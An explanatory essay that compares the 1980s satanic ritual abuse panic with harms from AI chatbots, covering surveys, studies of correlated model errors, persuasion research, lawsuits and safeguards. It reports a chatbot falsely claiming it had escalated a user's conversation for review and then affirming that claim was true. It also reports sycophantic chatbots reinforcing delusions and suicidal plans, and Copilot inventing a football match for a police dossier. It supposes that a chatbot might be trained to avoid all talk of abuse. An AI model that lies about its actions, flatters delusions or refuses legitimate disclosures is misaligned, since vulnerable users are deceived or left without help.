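Trust in chatbots varies by subject and by who is asked. In the Oxford survey, 67 per cent of respondents trusted them for health information and 38 per cent for advice on personal relationships. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of people worldwide trust the news they get from chatbots, while 37 per cent trust most news. In Britain, 6 per cent trust chatbots for news, according to Press Gazette.

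The Reuters Institute found that 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted chatbots for news, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all users find the health information helpful. A single survey cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust chatbots are the ones who use them.

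The wider public is wary of AI. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports on another Pew survey, in which 39 per cent of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help lonely people who turn to them, and 19 per cent thought the reverse. A poll published by King's College London found that 42 per cent of British adults deliberately limit their use of AI, though largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Rainie and Anderson report that 22 per cent of users have felt manipulated by a chatbot. Probably few parents in the 1980s were as suspicious of a children's clinic.

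Chatbots are also still a minor source of news. Ten per cent of people get news from them each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent call them their main source. Use is higher on the far left and far right, at 16 and 15 per cent. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so the answers can influence what else they believe. Across 27 countries, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they often clicked through to the original report, so more than half of the users don't often see where an answer came from.

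### How alike the models are

If many people consult chatbots, it matters whether they hear the same thing. The best evidence that different models make the same mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

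More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In one extreme case, two models from companies with no stated connection were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to almost all of these.

Random guessing is a lenient baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about hard questions, which models may all get wrong without having anything else in common. Whether models agree "too much" can depend heavily on how difficult one assumes the questions are and which models one compares.

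Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer 568 forecasting questions from the prediction website Metaculus about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated testimony, that makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance that something would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

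The correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro measured error as the gap between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event pushes all sensible forecasters' errors in the same direction. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no delusion.

Open-ended questions are closer to what people ask about their own lives. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most compared time to either a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. Its re-analysis found one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others, and showed that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The original test also counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score passed a threshold, but between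 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas passed it, apparently because they were answering the same question.

Answers to the same question are similar partly because they share the question, and comparing models with people helps control for this. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes that comparison on a scale where 1 means two answers are identical in meaning. Answers from two people scored 0.66 on average, answers from two different models 0.75, and two answers from the same model 0.86. The pattern held in every language tested. Some of the difference may be style, because models write in a similar polished way whatever they are saying.

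Together, these studies make it likely that models resemble one another more than people do, though how much more is unsettled. None of them tested how models explain a person's fear, such as why someone might dread visiting an uncle. Models' tendency to compare time to a river is weak evidence that they would give the same explanation for a stranger's fear.

### Agreement on the truth, and attempts to corrupt it

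Models also agree with one another because they are right. On a matter that experts have settled, any leading model will probably give the expert view. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories that researchers had told it to promote. If a frightened parent asked a chatbot today whether thousands of satanists had murdered children in the 1980s, it would probably repeat what the official inquiries concluded, whereas a trained professional in 1985 might have told the same parent the opposite.

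But this protection depends on the consensus being right. A model trained on the conference papers, handouts and television programmes of 1988 might well have endorsed claims of ritual abuse and cited sources for them. Spiro found some evidence that models pick up human errors in this way. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to be too confident or too doubtful about the same subjects as the models later were. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five subjects, so it could easily be misleading.

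Some groups plant false claims where chatbots may find them. A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda republishes Kremlin propaganda on an enormous scale, although few people read it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their replies to its prompts, which included leading questions and requests to write propaganda. That August, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* used different questions and found that only about 5 per cent of replies from four chatbots repeated such claims. The chatbots referred to the network mostly when a question was so narrow that reliable sources had written little about it.

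An accusation against a named nursery in one town would be a narrow question of this kind. A chatbot might find only a few websites repeating the rumour, and no expert would yet have examined it.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Neither reach nor sameness shows that people's beliefs change in ordinary life. Most evidence of belief change comes from experiments. Wardle, Brown and Scales argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026) that these experiments mostly measure attitudes over a short period and assume the chatbot is a fixed treatment, even though every conversation is different. For example, in the 2024 experiment on debunking conspiracy theories, a one-paragraph instruction produced about 1.4 million words of chatbot text.

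Wardle and colleagues read those transcripts and found that resistance was central among the people most invested in a theory. Some thought the chatbot was naive for believing official sources. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." An average fall in belief can hide people like these. Wardle and colleagues worry that some may have left with firmer beliefs, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how often this happens. They also note that nearly all the research has been done in English and in wealthy countries.

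The complaint about short-term measurement is fair for most of the experiments, but not all. Costello and colleagues still found an effect after two months, Hackenburg's team returned to participants after five to ten, and Tappin's participants signed real petitions. A more serious limit is that all of these experiments measured each participant separately, so they cannot show whether a persuaded person went on to convince a spouse, a congregation or a group of parents. To measure that, researchers would need to assign whole communities, for example by offering an assistant in some towns and not others, and then ask people who had never used it what they believed, which nobody seems to have done.

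The few field studies point in different directions. When Velez and colleagues hid arguments in an assistant that people used for everyday tasks, the effect was about a tenth as large as that of an open argument. University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments, without permission and under invented identities, on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Their unpublished draft reported that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did. People who post there have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. Wardle and colleagues cite the episode as unethical, and the Zurich researchers gave up plans to publish.

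Spiro tested whether language models had influenced a real crowd, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would have predicted. But the models and the crowd were both moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement was too small to distinguish from chance.

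This is only weak evidence that AI has no influence. The study had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, and it used later models to represent what people might have heard. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them. Ordinary users of a sycophantic chatbot may defer more readily, but no field study seems to have followed them or the people they talk to.

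### Officials who rely on chatbots

Therapists were among those who did most to spread the panic, and many now use AI. According to The Wild Hunt, the share of psychologists who said they never used it at work fell from 71 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025, and nearly a third used it at least monthly. Most used it for administrative work, but clinicians also use AI to summarise their notes, and a summary can add or drop a detail. A therapist who opens the file months later may have nothing else to check the summary against.

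Police, social workers and courts have already passed on AI errors as fact. In 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria reported that a child protection worker had apparently used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court. The agency had heard that the child's father used a doll for sexual purposes, but the worker's report described the doll as an age-appropriate toy and a sign that the parents were supporting the child's development. The commissioner concluded that the mistake had not changed the outcome of the case. But it hid a possible danger to a child, so relying on AI can lead an agency to miss abuse as well as to imagine it.

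In 2025, police in Birmingham, England, helped justify a ban on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv with a dossier mentioning an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable, who had earlier blamed a web search, admitted that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. The match was one item among several in the dossier, so the ban might have happened anyway. In the United States, two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings in 2025 and later said their staff had used AI to draft them.

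In each of these cases one official copied one mistake, much as police officers in the 1980s photocopied unsigned handouts. None of the officials had come to believe in a conspiracy. Outsiders could also find the mistakes quite easily by looking up a football fixture or a court citation. An AI summary that makes a child's vague remark sound like an accusation would be much harder to catch.

Kim and colleagues simulated what might happen if many institutions relied on similar models. They had models rank real CVs for 20 imaginary employers, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those excluded may have been unsuitable, and good independent judges would have rejected them too. The worry is that police, a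 clinic and a court might each consult a similar model and treat the matching answers as separate opinions.

British institutions were recording ritual abuse well before chatbots arrived. NAPAC reports that the Metropolitan Police flagged 391 crime records for it between 2005 and 2019, or about 26 a year. Police now train officers to recognise such abuse, so if someone reported a memory that had formed in a chatbot conversation, officers would already have a category for it. There seems to be no public record of an arrest, or the removal of a child, that began with such a memory.

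### The step with the least evidence

The forming of a false belief has by far the strongest evidence of the three steps from private error to public disaster. Randomised experiments show that chatbots can cause false beliefs, and chat logs contain extreme cases, but neither has shown that a chatbot can give someone a false memory of childhood abuse.

There is less evidence that institutions act on AI errors, but it includes actual decisions by officials. These cases are too few to show how often this happens, and none involved a widely shared belief.

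The evidence is weakest on whether beliefs spread from one person to another. Polls show that AI has a huge audience, and comparisons of models make it plausible that many users hear similar things, but neither measures that spread. In the experiments that came closest, people became more convinced of a theory but not reliably more willing to post about it.

A chatbot's error could still harm the public without spreading. The Birmingham police put a match that a chatbot had invented into an official dossier, though it had never been a widely shared belief. An official who relies on a chatbot can act on a false belief before anyone else shares it, and so far the documented harm to the public has happened this way.

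## What ended the panic, and the AI counterparts of those safeguards

Judges, reporters, psychologists, former patients and an FBI agent have all received credit for ending the ritual abuse panic, but some of them acted too late to have started its decline. According to Noll, the American day-care cases ended after 1993. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the Michaels interviews in June 1994, the first large jury award to a former patient came in 1995, and British psychiatrists published their review of recovered memories in 1998.

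The collapse of the McMartin prosecution, the first sceptical press reports and Kenneth Lanning's FBI report all came early enough to have helped cause the panic's decline, but that does not prove they did. The later checks could still prevent new cases in therapy, where the belief lasted longer, and help people already in prison.

### Recorded interviews and scripted questions

Telling interviewers to be careful does not work well if they already believe the story. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists described an experiment in which two actors dressed as park rangers visited a preschool class, and one of them knocked a cake onto the floor. Two weeks later, interviewers questioned the children, including seven who had been elsewhere in the school during the visit. The researchers had told all the interviewers to avoid leading questions, but had given some of them a false account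 of the visit.

Even so, 30 per cent of the questions were leading. Interviewers with the false account asked four to five times as many misleading questions as the others, and the children agreed with 41 per cent of the misleading questions. In another experiment, a researcher gave an interviewer a partly false report about a touching game. Thirty-four per cent of the three- and four-year-olds then confirmed at least one event that had not happened, but no child did so when the interviewer's information was correct.

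In the 1990s Michael Lamb and colleagues at the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), an American government research agency, wrote the NICHD protocol, a script that makes it harder for an interviewer to lead a child. The interviewer first tells the child that it is fine to say "I don't know" and to correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child then practises by describing an ordinary recent event, such as a birthday. Next, the interviewer asks why the child has come, without naming a suspect or an act, follows each answer with an open request to say more, and leaves specific questions until last.

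In 2007, Lamb's team reviewed field studies from four countries. Interviewers who followed the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as those who did not, and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice ones. The studies covered real investigations, so they are good evidence that the protocol changes how people question children. They are weaker evidence that it prevents false accusations, because in most real cases nobody knows for certain what happened.

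The protocol does not seem to protect suspects at the expense of victims. Researchers compared about 1,300 child sexual abuse cases in Salt Lake County, Utah, from before and after the police adopted it. After the change, prosecutors filed charges more often, and juries convicted a larger share of the defendants who went to trial. Other things may also have changed in those years, but one would expect the opposite result if careful questioning silenced abused children.

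The script's main expense is supervision, since interviewers tend to slip back into old habits when nobody reviews their work. The script also cannot undo what a parent has said to a child before the interview, so it would have come too late for many families in Manhattan Beach. Recording is cheaper and preserves the questions along with the answers. From 1992, courts in England and Wales could accept a child's recorded interview as the main evidence.

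### Who reads the stored conversations

Chatbot companies already store most conversations, so they usually have the kind of record that the Michaels investigators failed to make. But a record helps only if someone independent reviews it in time. The McMartin interviewers taped their sessions in 1983 and 1984, and the defendants still spent years facing trial.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full record of Allan Brooks's delusional spiral with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that the record runs to more than a million words and that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages during the spiral. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI. Brooks asked whether it was telling the truth,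 and it said yes.

Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies, describes a similar but much worse case. According to its lawsuit, ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking that detailed plans for suicide would lead to police intervention, but no human reviewed the details he gave it on the day he died. OpenAI has people who read flagged conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to cover.

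Outsiders mostly see chat logs when a user shares them or a court orders their release. In late 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The judge thought that removing those details, together with a protective order, adequately guarded users' privacy. The order gave the logs to newspapers suing over the use of their articles in training, not to researchers who study delusions, but it shows that a company can release records on this scale without naming its users.

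A full record can also help the company, as the McMartin tapes helped the defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, blame ChatGPT for his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his chat history showed the chatbot had not caused his death.

The scripted protocol has almost no AI counterpart. No chatbot company seems to have published a script for conversations with a user who suspects they were abused and have forgotten it. The small experiment in which GPT followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses suggests that such a script would be easy to build. Its most important rule would be not to introduce an act, a person or a ritual that the user has not mentioned.

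### The Michaels ruling

Kelly Michaels had served five years of a 47-year sentence when an appeals court overturned her conviction on 115 counts in 1993. The state appealed, but the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the interviews had been improper and set out what should happen if prosecutors retried her.

The judge would first hold a hearing without the jury, where Michaels would have to produce some evidence that suggestive or coercive questioning had shaped the children's statements. The state would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statements were still reliable. The jury would not hear any that failed this test. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 1994.

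The ruling corrected an old case directly, but its effect on new ones is harder to establish. The hearing takes place only after an arrest, so it can prevent bad interviews only if investigators fear losing the case. Some other states, including Pennsylvania, adopted similar hearings, while many courts refused and left the matter to cross-examination and expert witnesses. The hearing can also do harm, because a judge may exclude the testimony of a child who really was abused but was then questioned badly.

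American courts had already dealt with a similar problem in adults. By the early 1980s, several states barred testimony about events that a witness had remembered only under hypnosis. In 1981 New Jersey allowed such testimony on strict conditions. The hypnotist had to be independent of both sides, every session had to be recorded, and before the hypnosis began, the witness had to describe what they already remembered.

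Judges could apply the same conditions to a memory that emerged during months of conversation with a chatbot, because the logs would often show what the user remembered at the start. No court seems to have set such a rule. A judge could still consider the problem under the ordinary rules of evidence if a lawyer knew to ask for the logs.

### Former patients in court

Vynnette Hamanne had no memories of abuse when she sought treatment for anxiety from Diane Humenansky, a psychiatrist in Minnesota. In therapy she came to believe that her family had abused her in satanic rituals. In 1995 a jury ordered Humenansky to pay more than $2.5 million, and the next year another jury made a similar award to a second patient. A California jury had already awarded $500,000 to Gary Ramona, whose daughter accused him of abuse after therapy.

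The largest case involved Bennett Braun, who had done more than most psychiatrists to promote the theory. Patricia Burgus became his patient in Chicago in 1986 and grew convinced that she had belonged to a cult, eaten human flesh and abused her own sons. The boys, aged four and five, spent nearly three years on a psychiatric ward. In 1997 insurers for the hospital and the doctors settled for $10.6 million, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. State regulators suspended Braun's licence for two years in 1999.

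Richard Kluft, who disliked the lawsuits over false memories, wrote in a reply to Noll that an "avalanche" of them had made therapists defensive. He said many therapists decided that exploring ritual abuse was no longer worth the risk, and many stopped working with traumatised patients altogether. Kluft had edited the field's journal and knew its members, but this was his impression, and he gave no count. The lawsuits also don't explain everything, since Braun had stopped lecturing on satanic abuse by 1994, three years before the settlement.

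Insurers paid for these settlements, so they had good reason to worry about hypnosis and memory work, although there seems to be no published count of how many raised premiums or refused cover. The financial threat reached therapists who would never have read a psychology journal. But therapists could avoid it just as effectively by no longer seeing trauma patients as by no longer suggesting memories to them.

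### Lawsuits over chatbot delusions

Chatbot users and their families sued much sooner than therapy patients did. In *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*, Dupré (2026) counted more than two dozen suits by July 2026 over harm from long conversations with ChatGPT. One concerns Christian Faith Madison, 29, who had started using ChatGPT for help with emails and expenses. Her family alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her religious delusions and then her suicide.

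San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, including one by Allan Brooks, and paused all of them until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination argued that ChatGPT's design fosters dependency through its memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms and its "heightened sycophancy". The claims include reinforcing delusional beliefs, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

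Some of the people harmed were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in August 2025 and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her. Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit alleging that he talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours, according to Courthouse News. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to pause or dismiss the federal suit in favour of the state cases.

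These cases are the closest parallels to the ritual abuse accusations, because a relative became the villain of a false story. The lawsuits give one side's account, which the court has not yet tested.

OpenAI could avoid some claims if courts decide that a chatbot is not legally a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually treated software as a service, and that other claims will depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm in each case. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Therapists in many American states do have a duty to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

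The chatbot plaintiffs have a great advantage over Hamanne and Burgus because they have a transcript of almost everything the chatbot wrote. But a transcript does not show how the user would have fared without the chatbot, which is often the central question.

Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reports that a Florida judge let most of the claims proceed in an earlier case, over a teenager's suicide after conversations on the Character.AI app. The parties agreed in early 2026 to settle. No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a delusion.

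Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe, and say the harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions. They treat sycophancy as a way of building dependency. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent judgements of the evidence. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge returned that case to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

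Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more private suits in the same week. Two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Their lawyers say Hill wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information.

Insurers have started to react too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large ones, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

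### What the companies changed

OpenAI made its first well-known correction before any of these suits. In April 2025, users complained about an update to GPT-4o, and within days the company withdrew it, calling it "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). On the day the Raine family sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That October it said a new version of its model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations, by its own measure.

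Users resisted some of these changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back within days. OpenAI finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer and trust a sycophantic chatbot, which helps explain the complaints. Braun's patients also often defended their treatment for years.

Two outside checks in October 2026 suggest that the newer safeguards are unreliable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that ChatGPT did not send parents the warnings it was supposed to. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas after extensive testing. Neither check tested whether the chatbot agrees with false beliefs.

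Outside testing for sycophancy exists, but no organization does it regularly before a model's release. Academic researchers such as Cheng's team have tested models already on sale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in nearly all the models it tested from both companies. Competitors have a reason to look hard for each other's faults, but both companies had to agree to the tests and to publishing the results.

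### Professional statements and limits on AI therapy

In 1985, when the panic had barely begun, a panel of the American Medical Association concluded that recollections under hypnosis were no more reliable than ordinary ones and could include errors the person was confident about. Braun and others went on using hypnosis for years, so the published warning was not enough by itself.

Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists acted much later, advising psychiatrists in 1997 to avoid any technique that looks for abuse the patient doesn't remember. The full review by its working party, led by Sydney Brandon, found no evidence that memory recovery techniques could reveal real events. It appeared in the British Journal of Psychiatry in 1998, four years after the British government's inquiry, and was published under its authors' names rather than as an official College report.

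The advice was sound and probably helped later patients and courts, since a lawyer could quote it against a therapist who ignored it. But it applied only to psychiatrists, and anyone in Britain could set up as a psychotherapist without a licence. Later surveys still found that many clinicians believed in repressed memory.

Several American states have moved faster on AI than the professional bodies did on memory. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI, and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000. California requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people harmed by violations to sue.

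These laws may not cover the situation that most resembles the panic. A general assistant such as ChatGPT does not advertise itself as a therapist, so a user who talks to it every night about their childhood may fall outside a ban on selling AI therapy. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a plaintiff who hopes to close this gap in court by arguing that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised him on mental health treatment. None of these laws seems to deal with recovered memories.

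Guidance from professional bodies is at a similar stage. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association advised that chatbots and wellness apps should not replace a qualified professional. This advice is sensible but, like the 1985 warning, can reach only people who read it. Standard guidance does not seem to include the two most useful instructions for therapists, which are to ask new patients whether they have discussed their memories with a chatbot and to ask them to keep the conversation.

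### Reporters and official inquiries

Journalists spread the panic and then helped to end it. Television and newspapers largely accepted the McMartin accusations in 1984. In January 1990 the Los Angeles Times published a series by its media critic, David Shaw, on how badly the press, including the Times, had covered the case. That year Dorothy Rabinowitz questioned the Michaels conviction in Harper's, and Rosie Waterhouse questioned the British allegations. A 1991 documentary by Ofra Bikel raised similar doubts about a day-care case in Edenton, North Carolina.

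These reports mainly helped correct old cases, by bringing attention and sometimes lawyers to people in prison. They may also have made new cases less likely, because a prosecutor who had read about McMartin knew that a jury might distrust the interviews. The effect of the reporting is hard to separate from the effect of the acquittals it described.

The official inquiries by Lanning and Jean La Fontaine provided the best evidence against the theory, but they did not persuade everyone. Kluft, in the same reply to Noll, explained why he had not accepted official denials. The FBI had denied that organised crime existed until police stumbled on a meeting of Mafia leaders in 1957, and the American government had misled the public about Vietnam. He also said that some FBI agents had privately told him they doubted the official reports on ritual abuse. These were reasons to be cautious about a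 government's word, but Lanning's argument about missing bodies did not depend on trusting the FBI.

Open debate among professionals had a limited effect. More than 700 people attended the 1990 conference where Noll and Mulhern spoke. According to Kluft, Braun himself had put the sceptics on the programme, which was to his credit. One attendee, a believer, later wrote that a minority joined the doubters while the majority still believed their patients.

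Reporters have found many of the delusional spirals that researchers now study. Adler met Brooks through Kashmir Hill, who had profiled Brooks in the New York Times. Official inquiries are less advanced. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, with a focus on children and teenagers. No government seems to have commissioned a study of chatbot delusions equivalent to La Fontaine's.

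### The False Memory Syndrome Foundation and the cost of disbelief

Pamela and Peter Freyd helped found the False Memory Syndrome Foundation in Philadelphia in March 1992. Their daughter Jennifer, a psychologist, had privately accused her father of abusing her, and he denied it. The foundation brought together other accused parents, publicised research and collected legal information, and its newsletters attacked therapists such as Braun. Elizabeth Loftus and Carl Sagan supported it. It closed at the end of 2019.

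According to Noll, the foundation became a clearinghouse for countering false claims. It gave some expert help to families who had nowhere else to go, and probably helped lawyers find scientists who could testify. It seems to have done the most for people who had already been accused, though the publicity may have made some therapists more careful.

The criticisms of the foundation are serious. "False memory syndrome" was never a recognised diagnosis, and the name made an unproven explanation sound like a medical finding. The foundation could not know which of the parents who contacted it were innocent, since an abuser would tell the same story. David Spiegel, a Stanford psychiatrist who also replied to Noll, wrote that the foundation cast doubt on reports of childhood sexual abuse in general. He considered Jennifer Freyd's allegation credible, and pointed out that a person could also have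 a false memory that abuse did not happen.

The wider charge is that scepticism about satanic cults extended to ordinary victims of abuse. Spiegel noted that in the 1980s hardly anyone expected to learn of widespread abuse by clergy and the cover-ups that protected them. Nobody has measured how many people kept silent or were disbelieved because of the reaction against recovered memories. But the charge is plausible, because a police officer who has learned that "ritual abuse is a myth" may dismiss a child like those in Glasgow, who were describing real abuse by people in devil masks.

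Noll had also once been less dismissive. Both critics quoted his 1989 letter, in which he wrote that some patients' accounts of ritual abuse were "undoubtedly true", although he thought most were not. His later article does not mention this.

The Human Line Project is the nearest AI counterpart to the foundation, as it also supports people on one side of a dispute and relies on what they report. The over-correction could also recur. A company that fears lawsuits may train its chatbot to doubt or avoid any talk of abuse, even though some people tell a chatbot about real abuse before they tell anyone else. A chatbot that offers support and helps the user find a person to talk to, without confirming or denying the memory, would serve both people who were abused and people whose memories are false.

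### Checks that gave false reassurance

Professional credentials did not keep people from believing in satanic cults. Braun served on the committee that revised the section on dissociative disorders in psychiatry's diagnostic manual, and by Noll's account he told a 1988 conference workshop that satanic cults had operated in secret for 2,000 years. Noll was then in his late twenties, in private practice, with no university post. Similarly, chatbots score well on medical and legal exams, but this does not help them determine what happened in a user's childhood.

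Sincerity was no better as a guide to the truth, because the interviewers, therapists and most of the patients believed what they said. People make a similar mistake when they ask a chatbot whether it is being honest, as Brooks did.

Consensus misled people partly because they counted silence as agreement. Noll recalls that when leading psychiatrists said nothing in 1989, their silence could have meant that the cults were real, that the experts were unsure and did not want to insult patients, or that they were avoiding their duty. Asking a second chatbot has a similar weakness, since different models often make the same mistakes, but it can help when the second model is not given the long conversation. Brooks began to doubt his theory after he entered it into Google's Gemini, which rated it very unlikely to be true.

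Training made things worse when believers ran it, as in the seminars on ritual abuse. Developers take a similar risk when they train a model on users' approval.

### How long correction took

The delay between the harm and its correction varied enormously.

| Who | What happened | What corrected it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Orkney children | Social workers took them from home, February 1991 | A judge threw out the case and they went home, April 1991 | 5 weeks |
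| Bob Kelly, Edenton | A jury convicted him, 1992 | An appeal court overturned the verdict, 1995 | 3 years |
| Kelly Michaels | A jury convicted her, 1988 | An appeal court overturned the verdict, 1993 | 5 years |
| Patricia Burgus | Braun began treating her, 1986 | Insurers settled her lawsuit, 1997 | 11 years |
| Fran and Dan Keller | A jury convicted them, 1992 | They left prison, 2013 | 21 years |

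These are famous cases, so the times are not averages. The Orkney children went home quickly because the law required a judge to review the case soon after social workers acted. The others had to wait for an appeal, a lawsuit or a witness who changed position, which depended on someone finding money, lawyers or new evidence.

In 1992, Lord Clyde's official inquiry into the Orkney case recommended that professionals take a child's allegations seriously without necessarily accepting them as true, and test them by any available means before acting. Testing before acting is the simplest safeguard against the whole sequence because it prevents harm even if a false belief has already formed and spread. But it takes time, and delay can be dangerous when a child really is at risk, so an emergency removal still needs a quick review by a judge.

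Institutions have not yet adapted this rule to AI. No police force seems to require officers to ask whether a memory first appeared in a chatbot conversation, or to secure the log before the user deletes it. Officials are also not generally required to check an AI-written summary against the original interview.
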